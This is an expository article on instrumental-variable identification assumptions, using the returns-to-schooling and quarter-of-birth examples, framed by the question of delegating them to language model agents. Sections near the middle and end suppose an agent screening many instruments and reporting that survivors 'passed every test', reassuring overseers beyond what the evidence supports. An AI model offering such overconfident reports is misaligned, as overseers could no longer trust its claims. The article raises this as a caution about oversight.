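# Can language model agents be trusted to propose causal identification assumptions?

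## What an identification assumption is and why data cannot confirm it

Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with how changing a treatment would change an outcome. A randomised experiment measures this effect fairly directly, because chance alone decides who receives the treatment. Economists, epidemiologists and political scientists often have only observational data, meaning records of what people did when nobody was running an experiment. To estimate a causal effect from those records, an analyst has to add a claim about how the data arose, called an identification assumption. No dataset can settle whether such an assumption is true. Researchers have recently begun to let large language models choose these assumptions.

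### Why comparing people misleads

Suppose we want to know whether schooling raises earnings. The treatment, D, is a person's years of schooling. The outcome, Y, is earnings, which economists usually express in logarithms so that a difference of 0.10 means roughly 10%. People with more schooling earn more, and the obvious estimate of the effect is the average difference in log earnings per extra year of schooling.

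But people choose their schooling, and whatever influences that choice may also influence pay. In *Estimating the Return to Schooling*, a review of about a decade of studies, Card (2001) found that among young American men, a 15-point difference in IQ was associated with about 1.1 extra years of schooling. If employers also pay more for ability, the simple comparison mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of ability. Ability is then a confounder, a variable that affects both treatment and outcome. An analyst can adjust for confounders that a survey recorded, but few surveys record ambition or family connections. Even the direction of the total error is uncertain, because people also misreport their schooling. Card notes that this misreporting is usually thought to lower the estimate by 10 to 15%, enough to offset a modest upward bias from ability.

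In potential outcomes notation, Y(d) is the earnings a person would have with d years of schooling. The effect of finishing college rather than stopping after high school is Y(16) − Y(12). Each person gets only one amount of schooling, so at least one of those two numbers is always missing from the data. Every design for causal inference fills in the missing number from other people, and each needs a reason to think those people are suitable stand-ins.

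### Instruments and their four assumptions

An instrument is a variable that shifts the treatment and lets the analyst isolate variation in the treatment that is unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome. Card's earlier study, *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling* (1995), used whether a young man had grown up near a college as an instrument for schooling. Let Z equal 1 for people who grew up near a college and 0 for everyone else. Let D(z) be the schooling a person would get if Z equaled z, and let Y(d, z) be the person's earnings given schooling d and location z. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, uses this notation to set out four key assumptions, in addition to the background requirement that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

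| Assumption | In the college example | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Growing up near a college goes with a different amount of schooling | D is not independent of Z |
| Exclusion | Growing up near a college affects earnings only through schooling | Y(d, 1) = Y(d, 0) for every d and every person |
| Independence | Growing up near a college is as good as random with respect to ability, family and other hidden causes | Z is independent of all the Y(d, z) and D(z) |
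| Monotonicity | Growing up near a college leads nobody to get less schooling | D(1) ≥ D(0) for every person |

Relevance is the only one of the four assumptions that an analyst can check, by comparing the schooling of the two groups. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* (Labrecque and Swanson, 2018) calls it the only verifiable condition. Data can sometimes refute exclusion or independence but can never confirm them.

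Randomising an instrument guarantees independence but not exclusion. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu, and later analysts used the letter as an instrument for vaccination. As Imbens points out, a physician who receives the letter might also tell patients to avoid exposure to the virus, including patients who would have had the vaccine anyway, and that advice could itself keep them out of hospital. The Vietnam-era draft lottery, which economists have used as an instrument for military service, has a similar problem. Some men with bad lottery numbers may have stayed in education or left the country to avoid serving, and either step could have changed their later careers. The case for exclusion therefore depends on what particular people do in particular circumstances, as well as on how the instrument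 was assigned.

Standard terminology also blurs the difference between exclusion and random assignment. The usual textbook version starts from a linear equation, Y = βD + ε, and assumes only that Z is unrelated to the error term ε. Imbens observes that this one condition combines exclusion with random assignment, since any direct effect of Z on Y ends up inside ε. Some authors therefore use "exclusion restriction" to mean both. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) treats relaxing either one as relaxing a single independence assumption, because the two are mathematically equivalent in its framework. That may be fine for the arithmetic, but someone judging plausibility should consider them separately, because "college towns have better jobs" and "better-off families live near colleges" are different claims that need different evidence.

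### The ratio estimator

With an instrument in hand, the estimate takes one division. The first stage is the difference in average schooling between people who grew up near a college and people who did not. The reduced form is the difference in their average log earnings. The ratio estimator, which Muller, Winship and Morgan (2014), in *Instrumental variables regression*, call the Wald estimator when the instrument has two values, is

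(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / (D̄₁ − D̄₀),

where a bar marks an average, the subscript 1 refers to people who grew up near a college, and the subscript 0 refers to everyone else. The top line is the reduced form and the bottom line is the first stage.

Suppose, in an invented dataset, that living near a college raises schooling by 0.2 years and log earnings by 0.02. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10, or about 10% higher earnings per year of schooling. If people who live near a college differ from those who don't in nothing relevant except those 0.2 years, then that schooling must account for the whole earnings gap, and a full year would account for five times as much.

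The same calculation can be done with real data from the flu experiment. The letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points. Imbens reports the ratio of the second effect to the first as −0.125, with a standard error of 0.090.

Two-stage least squares generalises the ratio to several instruments, to instruments with many values, and to analyses with control variables. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* (Lousdal, 2018) describes the steps. The first regression predicts the treatment from the instrument and any controls. The second relates the outcome to the predicted treatment, instead of the actual treatment, and includes the same controls. With one instrument and no controls, the estimate equals the ratio.

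Monotonicity matters when schooling pays off more for some people than for others. The ratio then doesn't give an average effect for everyone. For a treatment that people either take or don't, it gives the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among compliers, the people whose treatment changes with the instrument. For years of schooling, Card describes the ratio as a weighted average in which each person's weight is the extra schooling that the instrument induced.

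This leaves room to disagree about what an estimate means even when everyone accepts the arithmetic. In Card's college-proximity analysis, the ordinary regression estimate was 0.073 per year of schooling, with a standard error of 0.004, and the instrumental estimate was 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. If ability inflates the ordinary estimate, we would expect the instrumental one to be smaller. The opposite pattern recurs across the studies in Card's review. His preferred explanation is that the instruments mostly affect people who face high costs of staying in school and who therefore gain a lot from an extra year. Another explanation is that the instruments are invalid. Heckman, Lochner and Todd, quoted by Econlib, object that most candidate instruments for schooling also correlate with cognitive ability, which violates independence. They add that the local unemployment rate mostly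 avoids this problem but is only weakly associated with college attendance. Instruments that are credibly unrelated to ability may therefore predict schooling too weakly to be much use.

### One dataset, two explanations

The invented example shows why a larger sample would not settle such a dispute. Write the model as

Y = βD + γZ + U

D = πZ + V

Here β is the effect of a year of schooling, and γ is the effect of living near a college that does not go through schooling. Exclusion is the claim that γ = 0. U collects all other causes of earnings, and V all other causes of schooling. U and V are correlated because both include ability and family background. We assume Z is independent of U and V, so that only exclusion is in doubt.

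Substituting the equation for D into the equation for Y gives

Y = (βπ + γ)Z + (βV + U).

An analyst who compares the two groups learns π, which is 0.2, and the sum βπ + γ, which is 0.02. Many pairs of values satisfy 0.2β + γ = 0.02. One is β = 0.10 and γ = 0, which means that schooling raises earnings and location affects earnings only through schooling. Another is β = 0 and γ = 0.02, which means that schooling has no effect on earnings and people who grew up near a college earn 2% more for some other reason, perhaps because college towns have better jobs.

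The rest of the data does not break the tie. People with more schooling earn more, even among those who grew up equally near a college, but a stronger hidden link between U and V would produce the same pattern if schooling had no effect. If we start with the explanation in which schooling raises earnings, replace U with U + 0.10V for every person, and set β to 0 and γ to 0.02, each person keeps exactly the same location, schooling and earnings. The table below shows this when V has a variance of 4, a spread of about two years of schooling.

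| Quantity | Schooling pays | Location pays |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a year of schooling, β | 0.10 | 0 |
| Direct effect of living near a college, γ | 0 | 0.02 |
| Covariance of U and V | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Variance of U | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| First stage | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reduced form | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance of log earnings within each location group | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Slope of log earnings on schooling within each location group | 0.12 | 0.12 |

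The values differ in the top four rows, which nobody can observe, and agree in the bottom four, which are observable. Because the substitution works person by person, every other statistic computed from Z, D and Y agrees too. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Apart from the variance of Z, the variances and covariances of the three observed variables supply five numbers, while the model has six unknowns (π, β, γ, the variances of U and V, and their covariance). A larger sample does not change either count.

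The exclusion assumption, γ = 0, identifies the effect because it leaves only one of a whole line of explanations that fit the data equally well. An analyst can instead allow γ a range of values, using methods that a later section covers. Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be, and the dataset does not supply that either.

### Why controlling for the treatment does not test exclusion

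Regressing earnings on schooling and location together cannot test whether location affects earnings only through schooling. With hidden confounding, location can still be associated with earnings when the regression holds schooling fixed, even if it works only through schooling. Lousdal's introduction for epidemiologists overlooks this when it defines an instrument as a variable that has no independent association with the outcome conditional on exposure. That definition is wrong whenever hidden confounding exists, which is the only situation in which anyone needs an instrument.

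The reason is that location and hidden causes both affect schooling. Among people who finished college, those who grew up near one needed no special advantage to attend, while those who grew up far away probably had one, such as unusual ability or determined parents. Within this group, living far from a college is therefore associated with hidden advantages that also raise earnings, although the two are not associated in the population as a whole. Muller and colleagues explain the effect with causal diagrams, in which a variable with two arrows into it is called a collider. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes.

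The size of the false signal follows from a little algebra. Let ρ be the covariance of U and V, and σ² the variance of V. The part of U that moves with V is (ρ/σ²)V, and V equals D − πZ. Putting this into the earnings equation gives

Y = (β + ρ/σ²)D + (γ − ρπ/σ²)Z + noise.

The coefficient on location is therefore γ − ρπ/σ². *You Cannot Test the Exclusion Restriction* (Watson, 2025) derives the same formula by solving the regression equations in full. In the example where schooling pays, the coefficient is 0 − (0.08 × 0.2)/4 = −0.004. Exclusion holds there, yet the coefficient is not zero, and it would be statistically significant in a large enough sample. In the example where location pays, the coefficient is 0.02 − (0.48 × 0.2)/4, which is also −0.004.

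The check can also miss a violation of exclusion. Muller and colleagues write that an invalid instrument will certainly show an association with the outcome after conditioning on treatment, but Watson's formula allows exceptions. With γ = 0.02 and a covariance of 0.40, the two terms cancel and the coefficient is zero although exclusion is false. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence, but a zero coefficient from this regression is still no evidence for exclusion.

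More sophisticated tests exist, mainly for treatments that take a few distinct values. Gunsilius (2018) proved in *Testability of the exclusion restriction in continuous instrumental variable models* that when the treatment is continuous, no test of exclusion is possible in general without further assumptions about the model's structure.

### The same gap in other designs

The discussion here is mostly about instruments because their assumptions are unusually open to dispute, but other designs rest on the same kind of claim. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a set of test questions for automated causal analysis, gives formal statements of the assumptions behind the common designs.

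Regression adjustment compares people with the same recorded characteristics X and assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment given X. When the treatment is schooling, this means that two people with the same test scores, parental background and region differ in schooling for reasons unrelated to their earning power. Researchers cannot confirm this from the data, because the data don't include confounders that nobody recorded.

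Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If one state raises its school-leaving age and a neighbouring state does not, the analyst subtracts the neighbour's change in average earnings from the reforming state's change. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the average of Y(0), earnings without the reform, changes by the same amount in both states. Similar trends in earlier years make this more plausible but cannot confirm it, because no one can observe what the reforming state's later earnings would have been without the reform.

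Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff, such as a scholarship that goes to every student who scores 70 or more on an exam. Students who score 69 and 70 should be much alike, so a jump in later earnings at 70 measures the effect of the scholarship. The design assumes continuity, which means that without the scholarship, average earnings would change smoothly across the cutoff. This assumption would fail if a second benefit had the same threshold, or if teachers nudged favoured students from 69 to 70. Every student who scored 70 received the scholarship, so nobody can observe what they would have earned without it, and the analyst again has to argue for the assumption.

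### Which step goes to the agent

Sawarni and colleagues divide a causal study into identification and estimation. Identification means deciding whether the available data, together with stated assumptions, can yield the causal quantity, and specifying a design for doing so. Estimation means computing an estimate of that quantity and its uncertainty from a finite sample. They describe estimation as largely technical once the design is right, and see identification as the main intellectual contribution of applied work.

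Software has carried out the estimation step for decades. Language models now take on parts of identification too, often as agents, which plan and carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code and web search. Among the systems that Sawarni and colleagues list, CATE-B draws causal graphs and selects control variables, and MRAgent automates Mendelian randomisation, a form of instrumental analysis that uses genetic variants as the instruments.

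*Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) is the most explicit in handing the choice of instrument to a language model. Han prompts the model to play a person making the treatment decision, such as a student considering college, and to list factors that would influence the decision but affect the outcome only through it. Han then prompts it to pick the factors least likely to be associated with named confounders. The model must explain its choices at each step. Han calls exclusion "fundamentally untestable" and its justification by human researchers "largely rhetorical", and sees language models as well suited to providing such justifications for that reason. A human researcher still makes the final decision.

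Delegating this step differs from delegating the computation. If an agent makes a mistake in a two-stage least squares routine, a second analyst can find it by rerunning the code. If an agent assumes γ = 0 when the truth is 0.02, the code runs correctly and returns 0.10 with a reasonable standard error every time. The overseer must then rely on the written argument for the assumption, which comes from the same model that proposed the instrument. A capable model could presumably write equally persuasive paragraphs arguing that college towns pay better than other towns and that they don't. Choosing between them requires knowledge of towns, employers and families that is not in the dataset of Z, D and Y.

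## What statistical theory says can be tested, and what a wrong assumption costs

The damage done by a false exclusion assumption depends on how strongly the instrument shifts the treatment. Relevance, the one assumption that data can confirm, therefore affects how much damage errors in the others do. Some diagnostics for weak and invalid instruments work well for their intended purpose, but none can show that γ is zero.

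### How a direct effect turns into bias

In the college example, the reduced form is βπ + γ and the first stage is π. The ratio estimator divides one by the other:

(βπ + γ) / π = β + γ/π.

The bias is γ/π. Suppose people who grew up near a college earn 1% more for reasons unrelated to their schooling, so γ = 0.01. If living near a college raises schooling by 0.2 years, so π = 0.2, the bias is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and a true return of 0.10 per year is estimated as 0.15. If it raises schooling by only 0.02 years, the same direct effect gives a bias of 0.5. The analyst would then report a return of 0.60, or about 82% higher earnings per year of schooling. The estimate divides the whole earnings gap by the schooling gap, so a smaller schooling gap magnifies any part of the earnings gap that has another cause.

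A failure of independence biases the estimate in the same way. If families near colleges are better off, and this alone raises their children's average log earnings by 0.01, the bias is again 0.01/π.

An instrumental estimate can easily be more biased than ordinary regression. In the earlier version of the example where schooling raises earnings, ordinary regression gives 0.12 when the truth is 0.10, an error of 0.02. With π = 0.2, the instrumental estimate has a larger bias than that once γ exceeds 0.004, which means that growing up near a college raises earnings by more than 0.4% through some route other than schooling. Verbal arguments about college towns are rarely precise enough to rule out an effect that small.

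Sample size does not appear in the formula β + γ/π. More data narrows the confidence interval around that value, so a large study with an invalid instrument gives a precise but wrong estimate of β.

### When the instrument is weak but valid

Weak instruments cause a separate problem even when γ is exactly zero. In any finite sample, people who grew up near a college will differ a little by chance from those who did not. If they happen to be slightly more able, they will have more schooling and higher earnings for that reason, on top of any effect of the college. Such chance differences matter little when π is large, but when π is close to zero they account for most of the measured schooling gap, and the earnings gap that comes with it reflects the same mixture of schooling and ability that biases ordinary regression.

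The estimate is therefore pulled towards the ordinary regression estimate. Angrist and Kolesár (2021) show in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* that with a single, completely irrelevant instrument, the median estimate has the same bias as ordinary regression. In the college example it would be 0.12. An analyst who sees the two methods agree may wrongly conclude that hidden confounding was never a problem.

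The confidence interval can fail too. With one instrument, the standard error usually grows as the instrument weakens, which gives some warning. With many weak instruments, two-stage least squares can produce a badly biased estimate with a small standard error, as the quarter-of-birth study in the next section illustrates. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, calculated that with 100 very weak instruments and moderate hidden confounding, a nominal 95% interval could contain the true effect as little as 1% of the time.

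### How large an F statistic is enough

The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, it is the square of the ratio of the estimated first stage to its standard error. In the college example, with two equal groups and a standard deviation of two years in schooling, a first stage of 0.2 years gives an F of about 10 in a sample of 4,000 people and about 100 in a sample of 40,000.

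The rule that F should exceed 10 goes back to Staiger and Stock. In their approximation, which works best with more than a few instruments, the bias of two-stage least squares is about 1/F of the bias of ordinary regression, where F is the expected value of the first-stage F statistic. An expected F of 10 therefore leaves about a tenth of the original bias. Staiger and Stock also showed why a statistically significant first stage is not enough. With ten instruments and an expected F of 4, a significance test would almost always find the instruments relevant, but about a quarter of the ordinary regression bias would remain.

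Stock and Yogo (2005) replaced the rule of thumb with tables of critical values. An analyst chooses how much distortion to tolerate, then looks up the F needed to rule out anything worse. To limit the bias to a tenth of that of ordinary regression, the cut-off is 9.08 for three instruments and 11.32 for thirty. With one instrument, the usual criterion is that a nominal 5% test should reject a true hypothesis at most 10% of the time, and the cut-off is 16.38. Many such results assume independent observations with equal error variance. Real data frequently violate these assumptions, according to *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* (Andrews, Stock and Sun, 2018).

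Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022) show in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV* that, with one instrument, the first-stage F-statistic must be far above 10 for the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, to be a true 95% interval however severe the hidden confounding.

| First-stage F | What it guarantees with one instrument |
|---|---|
| Observed F above 16.38 | The usual "95%" interval has at least 85% confidence |
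| Observed F above 104.7 | The usual interval has true 95% confidence |
| Expected F above 142.6 | The usual interval has true 95% confidence even if the analyst ignores the observed F |

The first two guarantees apply only if the analyst commits in advance to treating the data as uninformative whenever F is below the relevant threshold. Few researchers would do that, so Lee and colleagues also provide a correction, called tF, which multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on F. The factor is about 1.75 at F = 10 and falls to 1 at F = 104.7. When they applied tF to single-instrument results published in the *American Economic Review* between 2013 and 2019, about a quarter of the results that had an F above 10 and looked significant at the 5% level were no longer significant.

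Angrist and Kolesár accept the calculations but think the worst case behind them almost never occurs. The distortion depends on the correlation between the hidden causes of the outcome and those of the treatment, U and V in the college example. If that correlation is below 0.565 in absolute value, the usual test does not reject too often, however weak the instrument is. If it is below 0.76, a nominal 95% interval still contains the true value at least 90% of the time. In the three well-known studies they re-examined, the estimated correlation never exceeded 0.47. For schooling, they argue the correlation could be at most about 0.41 even if the true return were double the ordinary regression estimate.

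They also warn against using F to decide which samples to keep. A sample passes a strict cut-off partly by luck, and the lucky samples tend to be those in which the instrument happens to be most correlated with the hidden causes, so discarding the rest can increase the bias. They recommend instead checking that the first stage has the sign that theory predicts, which roughly halves the median bias with almost no drawback.

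*A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) is stricter than either side, arguing that the usual t-test behaves badly even with instruments considered strong by conventional standards. For a single instrument, Angrist and Kolesár's argument seems persuasive where subject knowledge can limit how large the hidden correlation might be, as it can for schooling. The stricter standards are safer in unfamiliar applications, where nobody knows how strong the confounding might be.

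Neither side's thresholds involve γ. In the college example, an instrument with π = 0.02 would reach an F of 104.7 in a sample of about 4.2 million people, which is feasible with tax records. If γ were 0.01, its estimate would still be off by 0.5.

### The Anderson-Rubin test

The Anderson-Rubin test avoids the argument over F because it never divides by the first-stage estimate. The analyst picks a candidate value β₀ for the effect and subtracts β₀D from each person's log earnings. If β₀ is correct and the instrument is valid, what remains has the same average among people who grew up near a college and people who did not. The analyst tests whether the two averages differ and repeats this for every candidate value. The values that the test does not reject form the confidence set.

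The Anderson-Rubin confidence set has the right coverage however weak the instrument is. When the instrument is very weak, the set may be infinitely long, which correctly reflects how little information the data contain. For a 95% set, this happens when F is below about 4. At moderate strength, with an F of 16, Angrist and Kolesár put the extra length at 15 to 32%. Yet Lee and colleagues found Anderson-Rubin results for less than 3% of the specifications in their sample.

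The test still assumes exclusion. With a direct effect, the difference between the two averages becomes

(β − β₀)π + γ,

which is zero when β₀ = β + γ/π. The confidence set therefore surrounds the same wrong number as the ratio estimator.

Under either explanation of the college data, a sample of 40,000 people whose statistics matched the earlier table exactly would give an Anderson-Rubin interval of about 0.05 to 0.14. That is a good result if schooling raises earnings. If location raises earnings and schooling has no effect, the interval is the same because the data are identical, but it excludes the true effect of zero.

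With several instruments, the statistic is also sensitive to disagreement among them. Staiger and Stock caution that a narrow interval can then be a sign of an invalid instrument, and that in some cases the test rejects every candidate value and leaves no interval.

### Testing validity with one instrument

Some datasets are incompatible with a valid instrument. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper first published in 1995, derived a condition that any valid instrument must satisfy when the variables take distinct values. To apply it to the college example, we can reduce schooling to having a degree or not, and earnings to high or low. One of the resulting conditions is

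P(no degree, low pay | far) + P(no degree, high pay | near) ≤ 1.

To see why, imagine knowing whether each person would get a degree and what they would earn in either location. Some people would have no degree and low pay if they grew up far from a college, and some would have no degree and high pay if they grew up near one. Nobody can belong to both groups, because exclusion means that someone who would have no degree either way would earn the same either way. The two groups therefore cannot add up to more than the whole population. Independence allows the analyst to estimate the size of the first group from people who actually grew up far from a college, and the size of the second from people who grew up near one.

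In general form, for treatment x, outcome y and instrument z, Pearl's instrumental inequality is

maxₓ Σᵧ max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1.

Only an extreme violation makes the condition fail. Suppose 70% of people in both locations have no degree. For the sum above to exceed 1, the share of high earners among people without degrees would have to be at least 43 percentage points higher near a college than far from one. For the 30% with degrees, the corresponding sum can never exceed 0.6, so the condition holds however large the direct effect is. Pearl claimed only that the test can "screen out very bad would-be instruments".

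Adding monotonicity gives a tighter condition. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) illustrates it with the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery decided which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid. Under monotonicity, anyone who would enroll after losing the lottery would also enroll after winning it, and under exclusion they would see a doctor equally often in either case. The share of people who enrolled and saw a doctor more than twice in six months must therefore be at least as large among winners as among losers. Similarly, the share who did not enroll and saw a doctor more than twice must be at least as large among losers as among winners. Both conditions must hold for every range of the outcome, and Kitagawa (2015) developed a formal test that searches these ranges for a violation.

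This test is more sensitive than Pearl's, but it still misses small direct effects. Suppose 30% of people who grew up far from a college have degrees, compared with 32% of people who grew up near one. Half of the graduates in the first group, or 15% of that group, earn less than some amount. The test requires that at least 15% of the second group have a degree and earn less than the same amount. If growing up near a college directly raised earnings by 1%, that would lift only about one graduate in a hundred past that amount, or 0.3% of the group. If half of the extra 2% who got degrees because of the college earned less than that amount, they would add about 1% of the group to the low-earning graduates, more than offsetting the loss. If the college had produced more graduates, it would have masked a larger direct effect.

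Huber and Mellace (2015) proposed a related test based on averages. People who grew up far from a college and earned a degree anyway would, by monotonicity, have earned one near a college too. We can observe their average pay directly. Among graduates who grew up near a college, such people make up 30/32, or about 94%, though we cannot tell which ones they are. Their average pay must lie between the average of the lowest-paid 94% and that of the highest-paid 94%. If the average we observe far from a college falls outside those limits, the instrument is invalid. If graduates' log earnings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limits lie about 0.07 on either side of the overall average, so the test would miss a direct effect of 0.01.

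Better statistical techniques cannot get around this entirely. As Gunsilius recounts, Kitagawa proved that when treatment and instrument each take two values, Pearl's inequality is sharp. Any data satisfying it could have come from a valid instrument, so no other test of the same assumptions on the same variables could rule out more. No general test exists when the treatment is continuous, as Pearl conjectured and *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (2013) also shows. Gunsilius adds that even weak restrictions on the model make testing possible again in theory, but someone then has to defend them. Reducing years of schooling to "degree or no degree" can itself make exclusion fail. A nearby college might lead someone to complete two years without graduating, and if those years raise earnings, the instrument affects earnings without changing the recorded treatment.

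A rejection shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but the analyst still has to work out which. Pearl points out that if the instrument was randomised, a violation of his inequality must come from a direct effect. A pass is much less informative, and Słoczyński and colleagues warn that it is not evidence of an instrument's validity, however large the sample.

### When several instruments agree

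An analyst with two instruments can compare the estimates they give. If both instruments are valid and schooling has the same effect on everyone, both ratios estimate the same β, so a large difference between them means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Overidentification tests formalise this comparison. In a common version, the analyst estimates the effect using all the instruments together, computes the part of the outcome that the estimate leaves unexplained, and checks whether the instruments predict it. *Optimal Instrument Selection using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) describes the hypothesis under test as every instrument being unrelated to the error term.

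The comparison can reveal only differences in bias. Take two instruments for schooling, with a true return of 0.10:

| | First instrument | Second instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on schooling, π | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Direct effect on earnings, γ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bias, γ/π | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Estimated return | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both instruments are invalid, but their estimates converge to the same wrong value, so the test cannot detect the problem however large the sample. Adding more instruments does not help if each has the same ratio of direct effect to first stage.

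This could happen in practice. Suppose the first instrument is having a college somewhere in the region and the second is having one within walking distance. The second might well have about twice the effect on schooling. If college towns also have better jobs, people who live closer to the college may get about twice as much of that benefit too. Instruments based on the same idea tend to share its flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are valid. The same objection applies to the consistency score of IV Co-Scientist, a system of agents that a later section covers.

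Overidentification tests can also miss biases that differ across instruments. Staiger and Stock found that the version they recommend can have low power against small violations. In simulations with invalid instruments, *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024) found that in most cases the standard test rejected them less often than the paper's own alternative did.

Disagreement between instruments is also ambiguous. Suppose living near a college mainly affects students whose families could barely afford to send them away, and these students gain 0.13 per year of schooling. A change in the school-leaving age mainly affects students who wanted to drop out, and they gain 0.07. Both instruments could be valid, and in a large sample the test would still reject because they measure effects for different people. Tests of this kind usually assume that the effect is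 the same for everyone, as those in *Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs* (2024) do. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) notes that a wrong functional form can also cause a rejection.

Weak instruments make the test more likely to reject valid instruments. With 100 valid but weak instruments and a hidden correlation of 0.75, Staiger and Stock calculated that one common version of the test would reject 47% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Even a correct rejection does not identify the faulty instrument. If an analyst drops the instrument whose estimate differs from the majority, the remaining instruments may be the ones that share a bias.

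### What an agent can automate

An agent can run every check described here. The calculations are short and software exists for many of them, so an agent could screen a hundred candidate instruments in the time a human researcher needs to argue for one. Some of this work is useful, because an instrument must be relevant, Anderson-Rubin intervals are more reliable than many published ones, and rejecting a bad instrument may save a researcher months of effort.

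But screening at that scale also favours some bad instruments. Filtering on F favours candidates that happen to be correlated with hidden causes in the sample. Filtering on agreement favours groups of instruments with a common bias, which a language model could easily produce by suggesting variations on one theme. The agent can then report that the remaining instruments passed every test, which may reassure an overseer more than it should. In the college example, the overseer would still have to judge whether growing up near a college raises pay by as much as 0.4% through a route other than schooling, because none of these tests can reliably distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

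## What re-analysis of published human studies shows

Human researchers have made judgements of this kind for decades, and their record is a fair standard for agents. Other researchers have since re-examined many of the published studies, some by reanalysing the original data and others by bringing in facts that the first researchers lacked. One of the longest-running disputes concerns another instrument for schooling, a person's quarter of birth.

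### Quarter of birth

In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, Angrist and Krueger (1991) used American school rules to estimate the return to schooling. Most districts admitted children to first grade only if they would turn six by January 1 of that school year, and most states let students leave school at 16 or 17. Boys born in the first quarter of the year therefore started school at about 6.45 years old, compared with 6.07 for boys born in the last quarter, and reached the leaving age after less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had 0.109 fewer years of schooling than the rest and earned 1.1% less per week. Dividing the earnings difference by the schooling difference gives a return of 0.102 per year of schooling, compared with 0.071 from ordinary regression.

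To support independence, Angrist and Krueger argued that a person's birthday is probably unrelated to any personal characteristic except age at starting school. They also looked for evidence against this argument. They wrote that the instrument would be unsatisfactory if better-off parents had children at different times of year, but cited work by Lam and Miron that found almost the same seasonal pattern in births inside and outside marriage. They then tested whether quarter of birth predicted earnings with schooling held fixed, and found no significant association. They acknowledged that this test works only if there is no hidden confounding. They relied most on a test among college graduates, whose schooling the law had not prolonged. If quarter of birth affected earnings by some other route, it should have done so for graduates too, but they found no significant association.

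To make the estimate more precise, Angrist and Krueger also let the effect of birth quarter differ by year and state of birth, which turned one instrument into as many as 180. In *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation*, Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995) objected to both the weakness of the instruments and their validity.

The objection that the instruments were weak came from statistical theory and the same census data. Quarter of birth explained only 0.01 to 0.02% of the variation in schooling, and most of the extra instruments added very little. At Krueger's own suggestion, Bound and colleagues replaced each man's quarter of birth with a randomly generated one and repeated the analysis 500 times. A random quarter contains no information about schooling, so these runs could not measure the effect of schooling.

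| Instruments | First-stage F, real quarters | Estimate, real quarters | Average estimate, random quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, by year of birth | 4.7 | 0.081 (0.016) | 0.062 (0.037) |
| 28, with finer age controls | 1.6 | 0.060 (0.029) | 0.061 (0.039) |
| 180, by year and state of birth | 2.4 | 0.083 (0.009) | 0.060 (0.015) |
| 178, with finer age controls | 1.9 | 0.081 (0.011) | 0.060 (0.015) |

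Standard errors are in brackets. In the last two rows, random quarters gave an average return of 0.060 with a standard error of 0.015. This essentially reproduces the ordinary regression estimate of 0.063, including any confounding, even though it looks like a clear finding. The only warning was the first-stage F, which stayed close to 1 in the random runs.

This objection applies to the versions with many instruments. Comparing first-quarter births with all others gives a first-stage F of about 68 (a schooling gap of 0.1088 with a standard error of 0.0132). Angrist and Kolesár would regard the usual inference as reliable at that strength, but their defence does not cover exclusion or independence, which the other objection concerned.

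Bound and colleagues had to look beyond the wage regressions to support the validity objection. They collected studies linking season of birth to schizophrenia, school performance and behavioural difficulties, along with some evidence that high-income families have fewer winter births. In the 1980 census, the families of young children born in the first quarter had incomes about 2.4% lower than other families. Other research had found that at least 40% of an income difference between parents passes to their sons. From these figures, they calculated that family income could produce a wage gap of about 0.95%, almost all of the 1.1% that Angrist and Krueger had attributed to schooling.

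Part of that 0.95% comes from richer parents' sons staying in school longer, which is not a direct effect. Bound and colleagues put the schooling difference due to family income at about 0.03 years. At 7% per year, that accounts for roughly 0.2% of wages and leaves about 0.75%. Dividing this remainder by the schooling gap of 0.109 years gives a bias of about 0.07, as large as the ordinary regression estimate. The calculation is rough, and it uses an income gap measured for children born four decades later. Bound and colleagues said they knew of no indisputable evidence of a direct effect.

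A follow-up, *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument*, challenged two of the original arguments for the instrument. Angrist and Krueger had noted that the link between birth quarter and schooling was weaker in later cohorts, as we would expect if compulsory schooling laws caused it. The follow-up found no such weakening in the link between birth quarter and earnings. It also found that birth quarter was associated with earnings or other job outcomes in cohorts that the laws did not bind.

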